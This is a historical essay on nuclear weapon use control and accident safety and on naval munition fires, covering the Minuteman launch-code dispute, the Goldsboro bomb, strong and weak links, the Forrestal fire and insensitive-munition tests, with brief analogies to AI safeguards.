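The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon "always" detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and "never" otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma. Fuze designers face a similar conflict, because a fuze must prevent accidental detonation without producing duds, but the nuclear version is harder because an enemy can choose the conditions in which the lock has to open.

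In 1962 Lemnitzer, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about to take command in Europe, told the Joint Committee why the military objected to the locks. He accepted that they were useful where foreigners might get hold of the weapons. But he argued that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons they could not fire. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device the government had hurried into service.

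This objection was sound engineering, because losing one headquarters would be a common-cause failure for every weapon waiting for a code from there. Holifield's committee had found evidence that supported Lemnitzer. At one base, the link to the NATO commander in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines. The committee had promoted the locks but opposed putting them on all American weapons, particularly those on the Navy's own ships. According to Bellovin, submarine missiles did not get a use control system until 1997.

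Some of the resistance had less to do with engineering. Bellovin (2025) wrote in *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that senior generals considered Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. The order arose mainly from worries about host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning the bases, though distrust of American officers was also conceivable. Bellovin's 2004 slides quote a general who had worried that Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, was "not stable" and had the practical means to launch his forces.

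According to the same slides, the generals came to accept PALs because the locks let them move small nuclear weapons close to the front line. Without locks, they would have risked Soviet troops capturing the weapons and using them.

The same dilemma arises during a war. Blair and colleagues explained that a president who orders a limited strike can release codes for only the missiles concerned. A president who fears that communications will fail may instead release a universal code that unlocks every land-based and submarine missile. Crews and command posts could then launch further strikes that the president had not authorised. Cancelling that ability meant delivering new codes and equipment by hand, which often took a full day at a missile base and could take weeks for a submarine at sea. The codes therefore give the strongest control in peacetime, and leaders can lose that control when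 they most need to keep a war limited.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known story about nuclear locks is that the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000. These missiles stand in underground silos in the United States, and two-person crews control them from underground launch centres. *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013), a popular version of the story, says that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had PALs installed in the silos, and that Strategic Air Command set the code for "all 50" missiles to zeros almost as soon as he left office.

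Several details of this version are wrong or doubtful. Fifty missiles make up only one of the force's many squadrons. The period in question lasted about fifteen years, from 1962 to 1977. The version also describes two kinds of lock as one. Bellovin distinguished the PALs that Kennedy ordered for weapons abroad from the coded switches on missiles at home, which were meant to stop launch officers from misbehaving. A PAL blocks the warhead, while an enable code prepares the missile to accept a launch command.

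The official record supports his distinction. Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons assigned to NATO commands, and in *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) the Department of Defense put off any decision on PALs for Minuteman until officials had considered a feasibility report. If the crews did use zeros, they did not violate the 1962 order as written.

The claim came from a 2004 essay by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command and campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. He argued that the Air Force had violated the spirit of Kennedy's directive because it cared more about launching on time than about preventing an unauthorised launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that when the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros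 "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 stated that under normal conditions the eight dials on the launch centre's enabling panel "will be set at 00000000". Crews might have dialled in a different number for a real launch, but the launch checklist had no step for entering one. A crew member only had to turn a switch on the panel before the two officers turned their keys. Blair recalled that the checklist also told crews to make sure the dials still read zero.

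His best evidence is a passage he quoted from Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, and it holds whatever the digits were. The passage describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them. New panels would work only after the crew received a code from outside with the launch order. If the command had to remove the code in 1977, the crews must have had it until then.

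The 1973 manual also suggests how the Air Force's denial could be literally true. As Blair quoted it, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. If that stored code was not all zeros, then zeros never enabled a missile, even though the dials showed only zeros. Whether or not the code was all zeros, the crew needed no secret from higher command, so Blair was right about the weakness in the control.

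A launch still required two people to turn their keys, so one officer could not start a war alone. But without the code, security depended more on the two-person rule, and Blair wrote that crew members had long broken that rule by sleeping on duty while the Air Force ignored it.

Bellovin credited the change in 1977 to Blair, who had complained to Congress. The command's own history gives another reason. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. That would leave one officer awake beside the controls, so the command needed a lock the officer could not open. Both explanations may be true, but an internal history is better evidence of what the command wanted.

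Strategic Air Command therefore accepted a real lock when it made a cheaper crew schedule possible, much as the generals in Europe accepted PALs when the locks let them spread their weapons more widely. The command's earlier panel had provided no real control. An inspector who tested it would have found that it worked, and would have discovered the problem only by asking where the code was kept and who could use it. The same questions apply to any access control that its operators can satisfy on their own, including one on an AI model. The Minuteman codes are now replaced every year, and MilitarySpot has reported that crews can send the new ones to the silos electronically from the launch centres.

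## Keeping nuclear weapons safe in crashes and fires

A crash can defeat several of a nuclear weapon's safeguards within seconds by burning, crushing and short-circuiting them in an order that no designer predicted. Engineers call crashes, fires and lightning strikes "abnormal environments", meaning accident conditions in which the weapon must stay safe but need not work.

At first, American crews carried a bomb's core, the plutonium or uranium that produces the nuclear explosion, in a separate container and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes during flight. Without the core, a fire could set off the bomb's high explosive but not cause a nuclear explosion. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* counts five American nuclear weapon accidents in 1950 and notes that these early accidents carried no risk of a nuclear detonation.

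Designers gave up this separation in two stages. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), weapons from 1952 to 1957 used a motor-driven screw to insert the core, so an accident that ran the motor or crushed the mechanism could assemble the bomb. From 1957, the factory sealed the core inside the weapon. Sealed weapons needed less fissile material and less maintenance, and crews could use them faster. They also suited missiles because, as *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) points out, nobody can insert a core into a warhead in flight.

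Switches, rather than distance, now had to prevent an accidental detonation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1958 that safety controls made this risk a "negligible factor". Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, was less confident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes a 1959 Sandia study that called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because the armed forces wanted weapons ready for immediate use.

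### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. The bomber was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Three of the eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, fell from the aircraft.

A 1987 Sandia review, quoted at length in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), traced what happened inside the first bomb. In a real attack, the crew would have pulled a cord in the cockpit to remove a pin. At Goldsboro the twisting bomb bay pulled the pin out, which armed a generator. As the bomb fell away, a cable came loose and the generator supplied power. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, its crush switch sent the firing signal. The signal went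 no further because the crew had left the cockpit-controlled ready/safe switch on "safe".

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in 1969. He found that the breakup and fall had damaged or operated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

The bomb's sensors had worked correctly. The bomb had fallen from an aircraft and descended under a parachute, just as it would in an attack. Fuze designers guard against accidents by requiring conditions that only a launch produces, but an accidental drop and a deliberate one produce nearly the same conditions. Designers therefore also need to require evidence that a person meant to drop the bomb.

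The ready/safe switch was supposed to supply that evidence, and at Goldsboro it did. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribed, an engineer remarked that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed". But the switch needed only a 28-volt signal to arm the bomb, and Weaver explained that loose or shorted wires could supply one. A crew member could also bump the control, or play with it when bored. The film mentioned some thirty incidents in which such switches had operated inadvertently, while Donnell counted 25 between 1961 and 1981. Neither count comes with the number of flights, so we can't use them to calculate a probability for Goldsboro, but they are enough to show that the last safeguard was weak.

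The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the indicator on its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. According to the official summary there was no explosion, but according to the 1987 review this bomb's high explosive detonated. Investigators examined the switch afterwards, which fits the official account better. They dug 50 feet down but did not find one of the bomb's parts, which contained uranium, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

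### Plutonium at Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The bomber carried four nuclear weapons. Searchers recovered one on land and, almost three months later, another from the sea. The high explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

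Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. Fire destroyed its four weapons, and workers removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and wreckage. The United States ended airborne alert the next day. Ending the alert probably reduced the danger faster than any new design could have, because it took the weapons out of B-52s, which had crashed repeatedly.

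Sandia also studied a bomb that could survive a crash without scattering plutonium. The hard case and insulation it needed would have added several inches to its diameter and a proportional amount of weight, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history of nuclear safety, security and control. Stevens doubted that the Air Force would have wanted such a bomb. The project had more success with a ready/safe switch that responded to a train of pulses instead of a steady voltage.

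### The Walske criteria

On 14 March 1968, seven weeks after Thule, Carl Walske set new limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. He chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Department of Defense dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. His two main limits apply until a weapon receives its prearm signal, the first step in preparing it to fire. Weaver also credited him with a third limit, on what happens if the high explosive goes off:

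| Condition | Maximum probability of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal environments, such as storage and routine operations | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments | 1 in 1,000,000 per weapon exposure or accident |
| High explosive detonating from a single point | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A nuclear detonation here means a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT. The accidents at Palomares and Thule would have met this standard, because they spread radioactive material without any nuclear yield. The first two limits cover only malfunctions of the weapon's components, so preventing deliberate misuse depends on locks and guards.

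Earlier requirements had typically limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. According to Stevens, this troubled Walske because, if the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 could have a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no official could defend. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident. Walske adopted their meaning for accidents and added the much stricter limit for everyday conditions. Across 10,000 weapons, that stricter limit allows about a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an explosion over their lifetimes.

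The second limit is conditional. It covers how the weapon responds once an accident has happened, so designers can't take credit for accidents being rare. If they could, a weapon with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash during its life would meet a limit of one in a million even if one crash in every thousand caused a nuclear explosion. It would look safe mainly because pilots were careful, and it would stop meeting the limit if the Air Force began to fly it more often.

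Commanders remain responsible for how often accidents happen. If twenty weapons a year were in accidents, and each only just met the standard, the chance of a nuclear detonation would be about 1 in 50,000 a year.

Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to increase the time or cost of developing weapons. Designers presumably believed that their weapons already met the standards.

### What fire did to the circuit boards

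Stevens took charge of a new safety department at Sandia in 1968. He had grown sceptical of contractors who used fault trees to claim failure rates below one in a billion. No accident data could support such figures. His staff tried to count the ways a circuit could fail dangerously. To avoid using secret drawings, they analysed an imaginary electric stove with switches like those in early nuclear weapons. Using Sandia's fastest scientific computer, they found far more potential failure paths than anyone could examine.

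The department therefore began to heat, crush and overload real components. Designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. In a paper with the same title as his slides, Donnell wrote that these assumptions had no technical basis and that some short circuits could lead to more dangerous faults.

The biggest surprise was the plastic in which manufacturers embedded circuit boards to insulate and protect them. Plastic chars in a fire, and char can conduct electricity. By early 1972 the tests had shown that every such plastic the department tried would allow short circuits within a certain range of temperatures and times. Engineers could not use a circuit diagram to predict where current would flow once the plastic had charred. In another test, a very high current charred the plastic around a board from a warhead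 that had just entered production. It also spattered metal across the board, which joined circuits that should have been separate. Sandia urged the government to halt production and recall the handful of finished units, which then received fuses to prevent such high currents.

The staff displayed the ruined hardware in what became known as the burned-board room. The hardware showed that nobody could predict what ordinary wiring would do in a crash or fire, so nobody could calculate how likely a nuclear detonation was for weapons whose safety depended on that wiring.

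### Why testing cannot prove one in a million

If a device fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim at 95 per cent confidence, engineers need enough trials that a device no better than the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. For small *p*, that takes about 3/*p* trials, for nuclear weapons as for fuzes:

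| Failure rate to support | Failure-free trials for 50 per cent confidence | For 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 700 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 700,000 | About 3,000,000 |

A realistic crash or fire test destroys the device, and Wolfgang noted that directly demonstrating a probability of one in a million would use up far more parts than the factory would ever make. The result would also hold only for the conditions tested. Three million tests in one kind of fire would provide little evidence about a fire that follows a lightning strike. Demonstrating the same probability for an AI model's safeguards would take just as many trials, and those trials are useful only if they resemble what users will try.

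Like fuze designers, Sandia combined independent safeguards so that their failure rates multiply. It required two safety subsystems for accidents, each with a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, for a combined rate of no more than one in a million. A third subsystem, which engineers do not count on in an accident, lowers the rate to one in a billion in normal conditions. The same design can therefore meet both of Walske's main limits.

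A shared cause of failure would invalidate this calculation. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, listed ways to avoid one, including different materials and forms of energy, physical distance and separate design teams. He also acknowledged that even the 1 in 1,000 figure is rarely measured, since 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 per cent confidence in it for one set of conditions. He wrote that the requirements are "asserted" to be met, based on fundamental physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

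### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

This work led to a design called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which is intended to make the weapon respond predictably even in an unpredictable accident.

The first principle is isolation. Designers put the parts essential for a nuclear detonation, such as the detonators and their firing circuit, inside a metal barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The space inside is called the exclusion region. Stray current should not reach the detonators, whatever happens to the wiring outside.

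A completely closed barrier would also stop the weapon from working, so the barrier has gates. Each gate is a strong link, a switch that withstands accidents and blocks arming energy until it receives a unique signal. The unique signal applies the second principle, incompatibility, which is that the weapon should respond only to something an accident is very unlikely to produce. The 28-volt signal that armed the Goldsboro type of bomb fell far short of this standard, because 28 volts was present throughout the aircraft's wiring.

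A unique signal is a fixed sequence of two kinds of event, labelled A and B, such as long and short pulses. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a maze in which the traveller can never turn back. Steel teeth in the strong link typically hold the correct pattern. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong event locks it in the safe position.

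Suppose the pattern has 20 events. That allows 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences, so a random source would have roughly a one in a million chance of producing the right one. It would get only one attempt, because the first mistake locks the switch. But Mueller and colleagues warned that accidents are not random. A damaged wire may send the same pulse repeatedly, so a pattern made only of As would be a bad choice, even though a random source would produce it no more often than any other. Designers look for patterns that repetitive faults are even less likely to produce than a random source is.

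The pattern must also be absent from the weapon and the aircraft's equipment until someone sends it. If a computer on the aircraft stored the whole sequence, one fault could release all of it in the right order. Keeping it out also means engineers do not have to prove that every cable and computer between the cockpit and the bomb will behave safely in a fire. They can concentrate on the device that sends the signal and the strong link that receives it.

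Modern American nuclear weapons typically have two strong links with different signal patterns. According to the Department of Defense, a person must enter the signal for the first link, and that input shows intent. The second link responds to the weapon's trajectory, and a sensing device inside the weapon often stores the pattern for this link. In an accident like the one at Goldsboro, the fall might trigger the trajectory sensor, but it could not supply the intent signal.

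Sandia kept these switches separate from PALs, even though both interrupt the arming circuits. Stevens explained that a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, whereas a PAL should close soon after the crew receives authorisation, so that the weapon is ready.

### A fire, step by step

Any barrier will fail in a hot enough fire. The third principle, inoperability, requires the weapon to become permanently useless before that happens. Designers include a weak link, a part needed for detonation that fails early in an accident. The weak link may be the capacitor that stores the charge for the firing circuit.

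In Donnell's illustrative example, the weak link fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the strong link at 1,100°F (about 590°C). As burning fuel heats the weapon, it passes through three stages:

| Temperature of both links | Weak link | Strong link | What prevents a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300°F | Works | Blocks energy | The strong link |
| 300°F to 1,100°F | Permanently dead | Blocks energy | Both |
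| Above 1,100°F | Permanently dead | No longer reliable | The weak link |

Safety never depends on the charred wiring outside the barrier. The engineers do not need to know what started the fire or how long it will burn, as long as the weak link fails first. Wolfgang called this the "thermal race".

A fire on one side of the weapon is the hardest case. Flames could heat the strong link to 1,100°F while a weak link on the far side was still below 300°F, so designers try to put the two links next to each other, where both are exposed to the same heat. This reduces many possible accidents to a question about heat flow, which engineers can model and test.

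If a power line falls on the weapon without starting a fire, the weak link stays intact and the two strong links have to block the current. Protecting against crushing requires a different kind of weak link, because a part that melts reliably may survive being flattened. None of these parts stops the high explosive from burning or exploding, so a weapon in a fire can still scatter plutonium even if its weak link fails before its strong links, as designed.

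### Two decades of delay

Refitting older weapons took far longer than inventing the design. In February 1974 Sandia's senior managers rejected a proposal to refit bombs already in service. Some argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway.

That November Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government about the concerns. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four others. Until then, he urged, bombers should stand on quick-reaction alert with these weapons only where national security absolutely required it. Stevens said the response was mostly to delay by demanding detailed studies. Donald Cotter, who had promoted PALs at Sandia and now held Walske's old post, came to see the burned boards with the general who ran the government's weapons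 programme. According to Stevens, they reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason".

A joint review of the stockpile found that engineers could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were. According to the National Security Archive's account of the 1987 Sandia review, given this uncertainty and the fact that no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, officials considered it acceptable to "do more studies" and make gradual improvements. Sandia later named four weapons that needed urgent attention, and the Department of Defense accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979. But in 1990, only half of the stockpile had the new design, more than twenty years after work on it began.

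The Air Force did not always use the safety hardware its weapons had. Stevens reported that it kept one version of the B61 bomb on alert on F-4 aircraft that could not send the unique signal in flight. The ground crew could have entered the signal shortly before take-off, but the Air Force chose to use a bypass switch on the bomb's case when it loaded the weapon. This left the bomb on peacetime alert without one of its two safeguards against accidental nuclear detonation.

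### What the accident-free record can show

Two critics have questioned how reassuring it is that there has been no accidental nuclear explosion. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, cited the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the mistaken belief that careful design and strict procedures are enough to control such complex systems. The journalist Eric Schlosser recounted the accidents in *Command and Control* (2013), whose subtitle refers to "the Illusion of Safety". According to Wellerstein, Schlosser thought that some weapons still had unsettling features, and that a country that keeps nuclear weapons should pay whatever it costs to make them safe.

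The critics are right that the accident record is weak evidence of safety. Wolfgang and Donnell both count 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. If each had been a fair test of the same weapon, 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detonation rate as high as 9 per cent per accident. Walske's limit is about 90,000 times lower. The evidence is even weaker because some of the weapons had no core in place and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

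The accident record also cannot prove or disprove the modern design, because almost all of these accidents happened before Sandia devised the strong link and the weak link. The case for that design depends on the weak link failing first and on the subsystems being independent. Sagan's concern about complexity applies here too, since Weaver acknowledged that independence becomes harder to achieve as designers add parts.

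The Department of Defense now states that all American warheads meet the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million criteria, although not every type has every available safety feature. Insensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by accident, but some warheads lack it because it is heavier and takes up more space. Weaver wrote in 2014 that the B61-12, a modernised version of the B61 bomb, would get new strong links and weak links, but that planners had shelved more substantial safety proposals because of their cost and development time.

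## Carrier fires and the move to less sensitive munitions

A fire can make a bomb explode even if its fuze works perfectly, because the fire heats the main charge directly. The fuze's barrier can't stop the charge from reacting by itself once it gets hot enough. Engineers call this reaction cook-off.

The harm a cook-off does depends mainly on whether the explosive burns or detonates. In burning, heat passes from each layer of explosive to the next, slowly enough that people may have time to get away. In a detonation, a shock wave crosses the charge at several kilometres per second and the explosive reacts almost at once, shattering the case into fast fragments. The shock and fragments can set off a neighbouring bomb, which is called sympathetic detonation. If a steel case traps the hot gas from burning explosive, the pressure rises and the explosive burns faster, until the case bursts or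 the charge detonates.

Aircraft carriers are especially exposed to both dangers because their crews park fuelled and armed aircraft almost wing to wing above the compartments where sailors sleep.

### The fires on Oriskany, Forrestal and Enterprise

On 26 October 1966, two sailors on USS Oriskany, off Vietnam, were putting away magnesium flares when they dropped one whose igniter was not set to safe. The fall pulled its lanyard and lit it. One of them threw it into a locker and shut the door. Ray Beauregard, who helped to draft the Navy's first policy on safer munitions, described what followed in *The USS ORISKANY (CVA-34) fire and munition explosions*, a chapter of his history of the programme. The locker also held rocket warheads filled with Composition B, a TNT-based explosive from the Second World War. Two of the warheads detonated in the heat and spread fire through the hangar deck.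 Forty-three of the 44 men who died were asphyxiated. Beauregard thought the losses would have been considerably lower if the warheads had not detonated.

The fire on USS Forrestal on 29 July 1967 began with an electrical fault. The crew was preparing the second strike of the day, with 27 armed and fuelled aircraft on deck. When the pilot of an F-4 fighter switched from external to internal power, a surge fired one of its Zuni rockets. The rocket flew about 100 feet across the deck and tore open the fuel tank of an A-4 attack aircraft.

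Two precautions should have prevented this. Crews were supposed to leave the rocket launcher's electrical connector unplugged, and its safety pin in place, until the aircraft reached the catapult. But plugging in the connector there sometimes delayed launches, so earlier that month the ship's weapons planners had agreed that crews could do it sooner. They did not tell the captain, John Beling, who had to approve such changes. That left the pin as the only precaution. *Was it the Radar?* (In Compliance Magazine) reports that a loader had already removed it, while the Navy's investigators thought the wind had probably blown it out.

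The pin might not have helped anyway. According to In Compliance Magazine, a second review, led by Admiral James Russell, found that the switch beneath the pin regularly shorted in bench tests, often whether or not the pin was in. The aircraft had six interlocks to keep a false firing command from reaching the launcher, but a surge could bypass them by jumping from the launcher's power line straight to its firing wire.

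Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* concludes that one sailor's "procedural non-compliance" can defeat a robust system of controls. This seems harsh on the loaders, since their superiors had agreed to the shortcut. The command's own list of underlying problems begins with design flaws in the launcher.

The rocket's warhead fell into the sea without exploding. The A-4's bombs were also unarmed, but the impact knocked at least one 1,000-pound bomb, and probably two, into a pool of burning fuel. *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy* (Stewart, 2004) summarised the timeline that the Navy's investigators reconstructed, partly from a deck camera that also recorded a clock. At 54 seconds Chief Gerald Farrier, who led the specialist firefighting team, was spraying the fire around the bomb with a hand extinguisher. By 80 seconds other sailors had begun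 spraying water on the edge of the fire. At 94 seconds the bomb exploded, killing Farrier and 26 other firefighters. A second bomb exploded nine seconds later, and seven more major explosions followed within about five minutes.

The explosions blew holes in the armoured deck, and burning fuel poured through them. Of the 134 dead, 91 were below deck, including 50 members of the night crew who had been asleep. Most of the remaining crew had no specialist training, and some used water hoses that washed away the foam other teams had laid.

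The fire on USS Enterprise, near Hawaii on 14 January 1969, began with a cook-off after someone parked an engine-starting unit with its exhaust pointing at a Zuni warhead under an F-4's wing. According to *H-025-2* (Cox, 2019), the exhaust could reach 590°F (310°C) at two feet, while 358°F (about 180°C) was enough to set off the warhead in 78 seconds. The warhead's fragments ruptured the aircraft's fuel tanks, and bombs began to explode about three minutes later. There were 18 explosions in all.

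Crews already knew about this danger. Naval Safety Command's *USS Enterprise (CVAN-65) Fire* notes that another carrier, USS Constellation, had devised longer hoses for its starting units after earlier incidents, but the Navy had not turned this knowledge into a rule for every ship. After the fire, engineers redesigned the unit so that its exhaust pointed upward.

| Ship | What started it | Killed | Injured | Aircraft destroyed | Estimated loss at the time |
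|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriskany, 1966 | A lit flare in a locker with warheads | 44 | 138 or 156 | 3 | $11 million |
| Forrestal, 1967 | An accidental rocket launch | 134 | 161 | 21 | Over $130 million |
| Enterprise, 1969 | Hot exhaust on a rocket warhead | 28 | 314 or 344 | 15 | Over $126 million |

The higher injury figures for Oriskany and Enterprise are Beauregard's, and the lower ones come from the Navy's historians.

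### How much the old bombs explain

The bombs that fell on Forrestal's deck were AN-M65s, more than a decade old, and they had come aboard the day before. Cox (2017) explained in *H-008-6* that the Navy was dropping its newer Mark 83 bombs faster than factories could make them. Collins (2017) reported in *Fire Aboard Ship* that some of the old bombs were leaking at the seams. The ship's ordnance officer called them an imminent danger and wanted them thrown overboard. That would have meant cancelling the next day's mission, so Beling reluctantly accepted the risk.

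Farrier's team had trained on the newer bombs and expected about ten minutes before one cooked off, with only a mild reaction when it did. The old bombs had thinner cases and were filled with Composition B, and age had made their explosions more powerful. At least nine bombs exploded on the flight deck, and Cox counted eight of them as old AN-M65s. The ninth was probably a newer 750-pound bomb that detonated because an old one beside it did. The other newer bombs burned or lay smoking on the deck without detonating.

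The extra minutes would have mattered. Beling told the inquiry that his crew had needed only three minutes to control the fire. The investigators agreed that no crew could have put it out in 94 seconds with the equipment aboard. When they tested ten of the ship's foam stations without warning, seven took 30 to 45 seconds to produce foam, one took four minutes and one produced none.

The old bombs were not the only hazard. Enterprise carried no ordnance that old or unstable, and the bombs that detonated there were Mk 82s, smaller relatives of the Mark 83. In Compliance Magazine gives this family a rating of at least four minutes in direct contact with fire, but Beauregard's *The USS ENTERPRISE (CVAN-65) fire and munition explosions* puts the first bomb's detonation at about three minutes. Fragments from the rocket warhead may have damaged it first, but accidents often involve fragments as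 well as fire. Better training probably did more than the absence of old bombs to limit the deaths on Enterprise. Cox reported that 96 per cent of the ship's own crew had been through firefighting school, against about half on Forrestal.

### Making a munition react less violently

Older fillings such as Composition B contain TNT, which workers melt and pour into the case. A plastic-bonded explosive instead holds explosive grains in a rubbery binder. The binder cushions the grains and is less likely to crack, so an impact creates fewer of the small hot spots where a violent reaction starts. In a fire, the filling is more likely to burn than to detonate.

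Changing a bomb's filling can make it much less sensitive. Beauregard's *In conclusion* reported that the Mk 82 and Mk 83 bombs met none of the Navy's requirements for insensitive munitions when they contained H-6, another TNT-based explosive. With the plastic-bonded explosive PBXN-109, they met all of them except the one on sympathetic detonation. The bombs that survived the fire on Forrestal contained H-6, which suggests that luck and circumstance strongly affect the outcome of any one accident.

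Designers can also vent the case by giving it a plug or seam that softens or gives way early in a fire, before the explosive ignites. Gas can then escape, which keeps the pressure low and makes the burning less likely to turn into an explosion. Like the weak link in a nuclear weapon, the plug or seam is designed to fail early, but its failure only lets out gas.

Packaging mainly helps against sympathetic detonation. Barriers between munitions on a pallet catch fragments and weaken the shock that reaches the next one. The US Army turned to packaging after fires and mass detonations destroyed stacks of ammunition at Qui Nhon and Da Nang, Vietnam, in the spring of 1969. The loss at Da Nang alone may have exceeded $123 million. Beauregard noted that the Army put more research into packing but kept using its TNT-based explosives. *O-086 Insensitive Munitions* (Doherty and Watt, 2004) reports that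 engineers had by then moved beyond replacing the explosive and were also working on ways to limit the consequences once a munition ignites.

None of this stops the weapon from working, because the fuze still delivers a shock that accidents rarely reproduce. A booster, a moderately sensitive explosive between the fuze's small detonator and the main charge, amplifies the detonator's shock. If the main charge becomes harder to set off, the booster has to deliver a strong enough shock without becoming a danger itself. On USS Nimitz in May 1981, a missile warhead's booster detonated after the crew had put out a fire on the flight deck. According to *U.S. Navy Insensitive Munitions program progress*, a new booster explosive has since "essentially solved" this problem.

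### From a Navy policy to a law

The Navy improved its firefighting soon after Forrestal and created a board to review weapon safety, but took much longer to adopt a general policy on the munitions themselves. Rear Admiral John Bulkeley proposed an "insensitive ordnance" programme in 1979. *The U.S. Navy's Insensitive Munitions program* recounts that Admiral James Watkins, by then head of the Navy, asked about its progress in 1983, after two briefings on fire and ship survival had identified sensitive munitions as a major problem. British officers had also described their experience in the Falklands war. Watkins signed the first policy on 18 May 1984, according to *Implementing the CNO Executive Board's (CEB) decision memorandum*. The policy covered every device that contained explosives, propellants or pyrotechnics.

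The Navy's engineers then had to define "insensitive". *The technical requirements for insensitive munitions* states that they based the criteria on the dangers most likely in combat and on how they expected the new explosives to behave. The second consideration means they set the requirements partly to suit what the available technology could pass. A stricter standard that no bomb could meet might have achieved less, but a munition that passes these tests is not necessarily safe in every likely accident.

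The other services were slower to agree. In *Third revision of the Navy Insensitive Munitions Policy*, Beauregard explained that MIL-STD-2105A, the 1991 standard that set out the tests and pass criteria, was meant for all of them. The Army and Air Force raised difficulties, so it came out as a Navy document. A joint edition followed in 1994. The disagreement is understandable, since an army can usually spread out its stacks of ammunition more than a ship's crew can. But Bowen and Maline, in *DOD Insensitive Munitions Integrated Process Team*, pointed out that the Navy also had to transport the other services' weapons, which often failed the Navy's criteria.

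NATO members share a policy for introducing and assessing insensitive munitions, set out in the standardisation agreement STANAG 4439. The 2011 edition of the American standard, *MIL-STD-2105D*, lists the agreement along with NATO's procedures for the individual tests.

In December 2001, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to ensure, "to the extent practicable", that insensitive munitions under development or procurement are safe "when subject to unplanned stimuli" (quoted in Tomasello, Hayden and colleagues, *U.S. Navy Insensitive Munitions Handbook*). Read literally, the law requires insensitive munitions to be safe but does not require all munitions to be insensitive. The armed forces have nonetheless treated it as the basis for the wider policy.

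### The six tests and the reaction each allows

Testers rank a munition's reaction from detonation, the most violent, through explosion and deflagration to burning and finally no sustained reaction. An explosion in this sense bursts the case violently, but no shock wave runs through the filling. A deflagration is a milder rupture. To comply fully, a munition must pass all six tests:

| Test | What testers do | Most violent reaction allowed |
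|---|---|---|
| Fast cook-off | Surround the munition with a fuel fire | Burning |
| Slow cook-off | Heat it gradually, as a fire in the next compartment might | Burning |
| Bullet impact | Shoot it with heavy machine-gun bullets | Burning |
| Fragment impact | Hit it with fast steel fragments | Burning |
| Sympathetic reaction | Detonate an identical munition nearby | Explosion |
| Shaped-charge jet | Hit it with the metal jet that anti-armour weapons produce | Explosion |

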